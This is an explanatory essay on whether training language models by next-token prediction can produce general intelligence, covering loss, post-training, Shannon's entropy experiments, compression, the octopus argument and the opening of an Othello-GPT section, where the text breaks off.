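# Can next-token prediction yield general intelligence, and does it resemble human thought?

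## What next-token prediction is, and what the dispute is about

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers use it to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some researchers and writers argue that the task is too simple, or too dependent on human writing, to produce general intelligence. Others reply that predicting text well requires understanding, and that the human brain learns in much the same way. The two sides often mean different things by "next-token prediction".

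### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) reserves the term "large language model", in its strict sense, for this function. The function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot.

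*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...". A good model gives "sun" a high probability and unrelated words very low ones. Grammar limits the next word to nouns and adjectives, but ranking "sun" above "corner" requires something like a fact about astronomy.

The probability of a longer text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

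P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, it gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, as a result, for any process that produces text, including a careful human author, some next-token predictor would reproduce its output exactly. So writing one token at a time does not in itself limit what a system can write. But the rule guarantees only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it.

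The score used in training, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. In the example above, the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, for a total of 6 bits (1/64 is 2 to the power −6) and an average of 2 bits per token. A lower loss is better. A token the model considered certain adds nothing to the total, while one it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance adds about 10 bits, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. Training software calculates how to adjust each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) slightly to lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens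 or more.

### Training, generating and computing

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, not from its own output. Engineers call this teacher forcing. If the text reads "The cat sat" and the model favours "dog" after "The", training penalises the mistake, but the model still makes its next prediction from "The cat". The method dates to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) still describes it as the implicit standard for language models.

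When someone uses the model, there is no true text to supply the next token. Instead, the surrounding program picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This is called autoregressive generation. The rule for picking is set outside the network. The program can always take the most likely token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most likely token, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2, which spreads the choice more evenly.

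Critics often conflate training with generation. A common complaint is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one error more than 86 percent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this complaint is about generation and assumes the model has learned to predict well at each step. If it has, a program that checked the answer and backtracked might correct the errors. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether training with teacher forcing teaches the model the right predictions.

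The trained network also performs a computation between reading the text and returning its probabilities. The loss constrains this computation only through its result. In principle, a gigantic table listing every possible passage with the right probabilities would score perfectly. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses such a table to argue that good output never proves intelligence, since nobody would call the table intelligent. (He thinks language models are also unintelligent, just smaller.) His logic seems right, but language models can't be tables of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of just twenty tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A network that predicts well on passages it has never seen must be computing something more compact than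 a table, and finding out what requires examining the network's internals.

A language model outputs one token at a time, but it can represent words it may produce later. This helps it write rhyming verse, because a model that chose each word without regard to the end of the line would soon get stuck, unable to go back and change earlier words. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found structures inside a model that represent the upcoming rhyme, and changed the model's behaviour by altering them.

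For this reason *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it as a fallacy to infer that a model must lack some mental capacity because it "merely" predicts tokens. The training objective is part of how the network was produced, and it does not fully determine what the network does. The objective still matters, though. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces several weaknesses of language models to their training task and training text, and draws the general lesson that the problem a system had to solve influences how it behaves. The same paper finds it remarkable that text predictors can handle rot-13 at all, a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

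### From base model to assistant

A base model is trained only by next-token prediction on a large corpus. Most people have never used one. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes installing GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019, on her laptop. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued her sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", then wrote that this president was elected to Congress in 1887. (The president in 1880 was Rutherford B. Hayes, who served out his term.) When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a muddled story about a Mrs. Taylor. Piper attributes this to the training data, in which questions are often not followed by answers.

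Her demonstration doesn't separate two shortcomings of GPT-2, which is very weak and also untrained as an assistant. Lambert gives an example that does. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" and correctly supplied George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The model could produce the fact, but it lacked the tendency to stop after answering.

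Post-training, all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, supplies such habits and much more. The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. For the larger of the two model sizes, this training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

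Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Training still uses the next-token loss, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

Reinforcement learning instead makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, which can come from human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give scores that match their choices. In the standard version, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has a predicted 88 percent chance of being preferred. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the language model's outputs too much. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, learns from the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

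Reinforcement learning needs no human judge on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Developers of reasoning models combine this with chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, with or without a human judge, the model practises on text it generated itself. The reward applies to the whole response, and there is no "true" next token to match. People disagree about whether the resulting model should still be called a next-token predictor.

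The order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists one open model, OLMo 2, that went through preference optimization before reinforcement learning and another, Apertus 1.5, that did the reverse. The line between base model and assistant is also less clear than it was in 2019. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's training text, so a recent base model may answer a question readily.

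Sources disagree about how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that users see. The 2023 paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, argued nearly the opposite, that pretraining supplies the knowledge and capabilities and later training mostly selects a format. On knowledge, the evidence favours *LIMA*. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an economics exam as a base model and 77 percent after training on human preferences, with little difference between the two versions across a wide set of tests. But *LIMA* appeared before training on checkable tasks became common, so it can't show what that kind of training adds.

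### What counts as general intelligence

The general intelligence at issue here is the ability to learn and solve problems across most domains, including new ones, at a human level or above. Other definitions exist, and whether a given system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure artificial general intelligence (AGI) against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent, with long-term memory storage among the worst gaps. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and conclude that such systems already exist. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and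 Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term AGI has always implied robust competence in unfamiliar settings and the ability to pursue goals without prompting, and that current models fall short on both.

The dispute is partly about facts, such as how badly models do in unfamiliar settings, and partly about what counts as intelligence. Chen and his co-authors, for example, say that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. No experiment could settle whether intelligence requires autonomy. The working definition above leaves out self-chosen goals and consciousness, but still requires the ability to handle new problems, which experiments can help assess.

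### Four claims argued as one

People who say that a model "just predicts the next word" may be making any of four claims, and a person can consistently accept some and reject the rest. For example, prediction might require a lot of thought and still be nothing like how a child learns. A system that only recombined what others had written might outdo every living expert, since no expert has read everything.

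One claim is that predicting the next token is too easy to require thought. The writer Tyler Austin Harper, whom Piper was answering, says that models write by "making statistically informed guesses" about which word follows which; the label "stochastic parrot" expresses a similar idea. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued the opposite in a 2023 interview quoted in The New Atlantis. He said that a system has to understand the reality that produced the next token to predict it well. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the next thing to predict is the professor's answer. The relevant evidence is how hard real text is to predict, what researchers find inside trained networks, and whether next-token training fails to teach some simple tasks.

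A separate claim, usually made in the models' favour, is that next-token prediction resembles how humans learn and think. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction shaped both brains and language models. Others object that people imagine and revise plans in their heads before they act, which Bachmann and Nagarajan report as a growing worry. Relevant evidence comes from brain recordings and from comparisons of what children and models learn from and how much of it they need.

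Another claim is that training on human text caps a model's ability at the human level, because even a perfect imitation of people is only as good as people. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* objects that much text records events its writers did not have to predict. For example, a doctor might note that a patient with a cough then developed a fever. Writing this down takes no skill in prognosis, but predicting the word "fever" from the earlier notes does. A model that did so reliably would need more knowledge of the disease than the doctor needed to write the note. The most direct test is to train a model on the records of people whose skill has been measured and see whether it surpasses them.

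The last claim is that the resulting model can only recombine existing material. Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply this claim to mathematics. They accept that models have produced correct proofs for some open problems but, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, attribute these proofs to fast search and recombination of known techniques. Human mathematicians also work largely with known techniques, so the claim means little until someone specifies what would count as new. Three kinds of evidence can help make it more specific: measurements of how original and varied a model's writing is, models whose training text stops at a known date, and proofs that specialists can compare with everything published before.

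## Shannon's guessing game: how hard it is to predict text

Before language models existed, people were the best predictors of text. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory at Bell Labs three years earlier, used them to measure how predictable English is. Published tables gave the frequencies of single letters, pairs and triples, but he had none for longer sequences. As Shannon explained in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, anyone who speaks English has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics, so he asked people to guess the next letter.

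Shannon wanted to find the entropy of English, the smallest average number of bits per letter that any code for English could achieve. It is also the lowest loss that any predictor of English could reach. He used 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If they were all equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits.

In the simplest version of the game, a person guessed the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learned the right answer, guessed the next letter, and so on. In a passage that began "The room was not very light", the guesser got 89 of 129 symbols right, or 69 percent. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

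Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. Dashes replaced most of the letters, but an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same places, could restore them all. So the letters a guesser can predict don't need to be sent.

In a second version, the person kept guessing until they got the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Out of 102 symbols, the person got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for only 8.

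Guess counts don't fix the entropy exactly. Suppose that a reader finds 80 percent of letters on the first guess and the other 20 percent on the second. Perhaps every letter is an 80–20 choice between two candidates, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or perhaps 60 percent of the letters are certain and the other 40 percent are coin tosses, which produces the same guess counts but an entropy of only 0.4 bits. Matt Mahoney, who works on text compression, traces the uncertainty to the fact that many different sets of probabilities produce the same ranking of guesses. Shannon proved that the entropy H lies between two such extremes:

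Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess number i.

Shannon took the samples for his main estimate from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the guesser knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon summarized this as roughly one bit per letter. He warned of considerable sampling error. The lower bound also strictly applies only to a perfect guesser, though he had reasons to think it held anyway.

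In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet on the next symbol, at odds of 27 to 1, instead of guessing it. A player who puts half of their money on the right letter ends the round with 13.5 times what they had. The growth of the player's capital therefore shows the probability they gave to each true letter, which is what the loss measures. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, give the result as 1.25 bits per character on the same book. This is an upper bound, because a better gambler could lower it. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later argued from computer simulations of the game that the true value is probably below 1.0 or 1.1 bits.

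Machines were much worse than people at predicting text at the time. In the early 1990s, a model that predicted each word from the two before it needed 1.75 bits per character, on a different collection of text. Later that decade, Kontoyiannis, an information theorist at Stanford, was still asking why people were so much more efficient at this than machines.

### People against language models

By 2022, language models had overtaken people at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a version of Shannon's game with tokens instead of letters, using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each step the player named the single most likely next token, then saw the right answer. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model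 from 2020, was right 56 percent of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many parameters, also beat every player.

Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They weren't sure whether this was because word fragments had confused people or because the filter also removed rare names, which models predict well. They cite Goldstein and colleagues (2022), who found a smaller gap in the same direction using a podcast transcript. In that study, 50 people taken together scored 28 percent and GPT-2 scored 36 percent.

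A model's training loss depends on the probability it gives to the true token, not on whether that token was its top guess, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits means a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small GPT-2 model. The players rated how likely each was to be the real one, choosing from eleven options between 1 and 99 percent. The researchers estimated from 1,640 answers that people's perplexity is higher than that of even the small GPT-2.

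This second result is less reliable. It covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring hard to follow, and the scoring heavily penalizes a person who says 99 percent when they should say 90, whether or not they understand the text. It is still better than the estimate it replaced, from a 2020 presentation that put human perplexity at 12, much better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues found that the 12 came from earlier researchers, who had fitted a curve to people's ratings of sentences from weak models and extended it far beyond the data.

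These models are now old, and Shlegeris and colleagues already thought it very unlikely that even the best human players could beat substantially larger ones. Yet the winning models were weak. GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, but its output for Kelsey Piper included the false claim that the president in 1880 was the first ever to resign under fire, which those people could have corrected.

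Predicting text is a different skill from writing it. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to every way the author might have continued it. That includes the choice between "big" and "large", the spelling of rare surnames and the usual wording of a cookie notice. People rarely practise this, and nobody judges their intelligence by it. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that they could still be bad at planning. So beating people at next-token prediction is not evidence of human-level intelligence. Training also continues past the human level at this skill, which small models passed years ago.

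### Prediction as compression

Shannon's twins suggest a practical way to shrink a file. If the sender and receiver have the same predictor, the sender only needs to transmit what the predictor couldn't guess. A method called arithmetic coding does this with almost no waste.

In the earlier example, a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the true first token gets the half from 0 to 0.5. The coder divides that half among the possible second tokens, and the true one gets a quarter of it, perhaps from 0.125 to 0.25. The true third token gets an eighth of that interval, perhaps from 0.125 to 0.140625. The final interval has a width of 1/64, and the six binary digits 001000 are enough to identify it. The receiver runs the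 same model, makes the same divisions and, at each step, picks the token whose interval contains the encoded number.

The total loss on this text was also 6 bits, because the length of an arithmetic code is always within a bit or two of the total loss for the entire text. Training a model to predict better is therefore the same as training it to compress better. Any compression program can also be used as a predictor, by treating continuations that add fewer bits to the compressed file as more likely.

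Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and compared the results with those of ordinary compression programs. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

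| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, yet it beat the specialised programs on images and speech. (The paper's abstract gives it better figures, 43.4 and 16.4 percent.) It saw only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording within that span. The small network in the table, with 3.2 million parameters, predicts Wikipedia well but more than doubles the size of image files, so good text prediction doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds of data.

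The compressed size should include the model, because the receiver needs a copy of it to recover the data. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes, so including it makes a compressed gigabyte about 140 times larger than the original. The model's size would become negligible only for a far larger body of data.

On the Wikipedia file, 8.3 percent is about 0.66 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range. The comparison is loose, because the file includes a lot of repetitive formatting code and Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia. But it suggests that there is little room left to improve at predicting this kind of text.

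Some researchers have long believed that compression and intelligence are closely related. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this idea from Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence to the Hutter Prize, a competition for compressing Wikipedia that began in 2006. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 31 language models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them, and compared the results with the models' average scores on twelve tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as bits per character fall. A model's compression predicted its average score to within about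 3 points.

The relationship depended on matching the text to the skill being tested. How well a model compressed code, for example, was a much poorer guide to its general knowledge. Huang and colleagues left three models out of the mathematics comparison because those models had probably seen the test material in training. They also studied only base models, so the result does not show what post-training adds.

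They call the relationship a universal principle, which seems too strong. All 31 systems were language models that had learned in roughly the same way, and more data and larger networks tend to improve both compression and test scores. People would fall far from the line. If Shlegeris and colleagues are right, people compress text worse than GPT-2 but solve problems that it can't. Loss is a good way to rank similar models by ability, but not to compare models with brains.

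### Solomonoff induction, the ideal limit

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a perfect predictor, now called Solomonoff induction. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. As the data arrive, programs that predicted them well gain weight relative to those that didn't.

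Delétang and colleagues give the property that makes this ideal. For any program q and any sequence x, Solomonoff's predictor S satisfies

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + length of q in bits

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any program by at most the program's length in bits. If a 1,000-bit program could predict some sequence perfectly, Solomonoff's predictor would lose at most 1,000 bits on it in total, even if the sequence ran to a billion symbols. This limit holds even though the predictor isn't given the right program in advance.

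This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that prediction, taken far enough, leads to something like understanding. If a compact set of rules lies behind the data, a perfect predictor will end up using them. But the guarantee depends on considering all possible programs, which no computer can do, and it is useful only if a reasonably short program can describe the process that produces the data. A trained network is limited in size and in how much it can calculate for each token. Training adjusts the network in small steps rather than comparing it with every alternative, and those steps may never reach the best program even when the network could represent it.

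### The detective novel and the missing ceiling

Real text could still require a great deal of thought to predict. The best-known argument for this is Ilya Sutskever's, transcribed in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*. He describes a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the criminal's name is... To predict the next word, a model has to work out who did it. Sutskever made the point more generally in a March 2023 conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that a network trained to predict the next word across many internet texts learns a world model, an internal representation of what the text is about.

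Researchers have since asked models to name the culprits in real stories. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) used published mystery novels and short stories, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right person in 84 percent of them. This differs slightly from Sutskever's test because the stories include works by Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie, and a model trained on discussions of a famous plot may simply recall the culprit. Gupta tried to control for this by changing the characters' names, which lowered accuracy by only about 1 to 3 percent. That rules out memorisation that depends on the names, but a model could still recognise the plot and recall who was guilty.

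A predictor can also do well without following the clues. *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) notes that detective novels are very consistent in structure. Writers have published lists of rules for them. A reader who always suspects the helpful character with no obvious motive will identify the culprit more often than one who guesses at random.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues more broadly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers with their two prime factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model given 8633 must find the factors to predict what follows, and for very large numbers no known method can do this in a reasonable time. Similarly, scientists write a paper's results section after seeing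 the outcome, but the model has to predict that outcome, as with the doctor's note about the fever.

Human mistakes give another example. A person can make an error without knowing anything about it, but predicting exactly which error they will make requires knowing them very well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a foolish character without being foolish herself. He distinguishes predictors, which have to anticipate what a particular human will actually write, from imitators, which can produce anything that looks human. He also thinks a system trained on such a different task would probably not think the way people do.

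If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, illustrates the same idea with a transcript of a physics professor answering a question. To predict the answer, a model needs to work out how the professor will understand the question, what they know and how they will apply it. If the model can predict an answer that is new to physics, it can do at least that much physics. This seems right, but it applies only if a model can predict such an answer.

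Yudkowsky also wrote that it is a "naked mathematical truth" that the models' task is harder than being a human. Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that neither task has a fixed standard, since people could also always achieve their goals better than they do. One offered a comparison in which the order reverses, arguing that predicting what a person's eyes will detect well enough to live a normal human life is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly. Defenders replied, and Yudkowsky confirmed, that he meant only that training on text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This more modest claim is true, and it is enough to refute the idea that next-token prediction is too easy to require thought.

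### How much of the loss depends on reasoning

A task can be extremely hard in places and still teach a model little, if the model can get nearly all of the available score without attempting the hard parts. By Shannon's estimates, much of the predictability of English comes from short-range patterns. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.7 bits per letter. Patterns extending over at most eight letters, mostly spelling and common short words, reduce it to about 2.3 bits. Everything a reader can use from the previous hundred letters, including grammar, topic and meaning, reduces it by only about another 1.3 bits.

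The gain from predicting the detective's announcement is far smaller. Suppose there are eight equally plausible suspects. A model that gives each the same probability loses 3 bits on the name, and one that is nearly certain of the right suspect loses almost nothing. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is 0.00003 bits per token. This would be too small to notice on a graph, since GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Shlegeris and colleagues tested, had an average loss of about 3.6 bits per token on varied text.

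A model may also never learn to make the hardest predictions. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers. On a list like his, a model can learn the format and spread its probability evenly over the possible digits, for a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit. The loss on those digits stays high, but no small change to the network will lower it.

Even if deduction improves the average prediction only slightly, a model can get a lot of practice at it. If only one token in every 100,000 depended on a real deduction, a training set of 5 trillion tokens would contain 50 million such tokens. The same kinds of deduction help predict stories, court reports, proofs and computer code, so a method that works in all of them improves prediction more than a trick that works in one. Once a model has mastered spelling, it can only improve by learning other things, which may be why the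 remaining differences in compression between models track their test scores as closely as Huang and colleagues found.

Reasoning lowers the loss, though usually by very little at a time. Whether a network learns to reason or finds a cheaper approximation depends on which one training reaches first. A low average loss doesn't show which one it learned, because the approximation may work well on familiar text and fail elsewhere. Sutskever has become more cautious on this point. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*).

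## The octopus test and the Othello model: whether text alone can teach what it is about

Three years before Sutskever said that prediction produces a world model, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that no amount of text can teach a system what the text means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make much of their case with a story about an octopus. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

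### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and good at spotting statistical patterns, but he starts with no English and can't visit or see the islands. In time he learns to predict very accurately how B will reply to A. He may also notice that some words, such as "coconut" and "mango", turn up in similar places. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

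O manages small talk, because his replies mostly have to be friendly and coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks what he thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help, and A would realize that O isn't B if she survived the attack.

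Bender and Koller argue from two premises. The first is that meaning is a relation between form, the observable part of language such as sounds or typed characters, and the speaker's communicative intent, which lies outside language. That intent might be to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable. Understanding an expression means working out the intent from the form. The second premise is that a language model trains on form alone, unlike children, who learn words while attending to things together with other people. If both are true, the training data contain only one side of the relation, and more data won't supply the other. In the catapult exchange, A supplied all the meaning herself because she assumed that a person had meant something by the reply.

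Bender and Koller also give a version of the octopus test that uses computer code. Someone trains a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without any record of a program running. They then ask the model to run a program and report the output. Bender and Koller admit that this looks unfair, but they use it to show that the code doesn't include the information needed to execute it.

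In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues took the argument further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as stitching together pieces of language by how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. ("Stochastic" means random.) They were mostly concerned with the practical consequences. Readers of fluent text assume that someone meant it, as A did, and so may trust output that is false or prejudiced. A model trained on a huge number of unchecked web pages will also pick up the prejudices in them.

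The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up badly. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, and one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave eight. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model. In the same year OpenAI reported that GPT-3, also a base model, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when shown a few examples. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears too, but they learned from many people's writing about bears, whereas the octopus had only the messages of two islanders.

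Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text would help. They answered that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But as with Maudlin's giant table, memorising isn't the only way to produce the right output. A system could compute its replies instead, without necessarily understanding them in Bender and Koller's sense.

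Public Java code includes unit tests, short programs that specify what another program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn something of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This concession may matter more than they thought, because next-token prediction doesn't seem to need that. If a test specifies that add(3, 5) should equal some number, that number is the next token, and a model lowers its loss by predicting it correctly. Records of events in ordinary writing, like the doctor's note about the fever, work in a similar way. They carry information about how the world behaves, even though they don't attach any word to an object.

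### Other accounts of meaning

Some critics reject the definition of meaning behind the octopus test. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A person who understands "aunt" knows that an aunt is a parent's sister and that any children she has are one's cousins. Words like "prime" and "justice" have no object to point at. Text is full of such relations between concepts, so a system could learn this part of meaning from it.

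Bender and Koller cite an older objection to ideas of this kind, from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He argued that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese. The argument is persuasive for a single dictionary, but less clearly so for a very large body of text, because the relations among its words might fit only one plausible subject matter. Even if they did, it would still be an open question whether the system's words are about that subject matter.

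Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen took up that problem in 2023, drawing on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because others in his community could tell them apart. On this view, words keep their reference as people pass them on, and a model trained on human writing may inherit it. O might then refer to coconuts when he sends the word "coconut", although he couldn't pick one out. The main difficulty is that Kripke required the person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do, and it is uncertain whether a language model has that intention.

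Neither view predicts what a model will be able to do, but mathematical work comes a little closer. In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues studied learners that can check whether statements such as "these two expressions are equal" are true in a language. Such a learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If the value depends on context, as it does in most human language, the task can become impossible for any program.

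A year later Merrill and other colleagues proved a more hopeful result. They assumed that writers avoid saying what they have already implied. Someone who has written "I have a dog" is unlikely to add "I have an animal", so the low probability of the second sentence is evidence that it follows from the first. One could therefore work out which sentences entail which from a model that had learned the probabilities of text perfectly. Real models and writers only approximate these assumptions. Entailment also relates sentences only to other sentences, so Harnad could still object.

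### Othello-GPT

Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a network trained only on form builds a model of what the form describes. A representation counts as a world model here only if it covers the state and rules of what the text is about and the system uses it to predict. Board games make good test cases because their state and rules are known exactly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) chose Othello for *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

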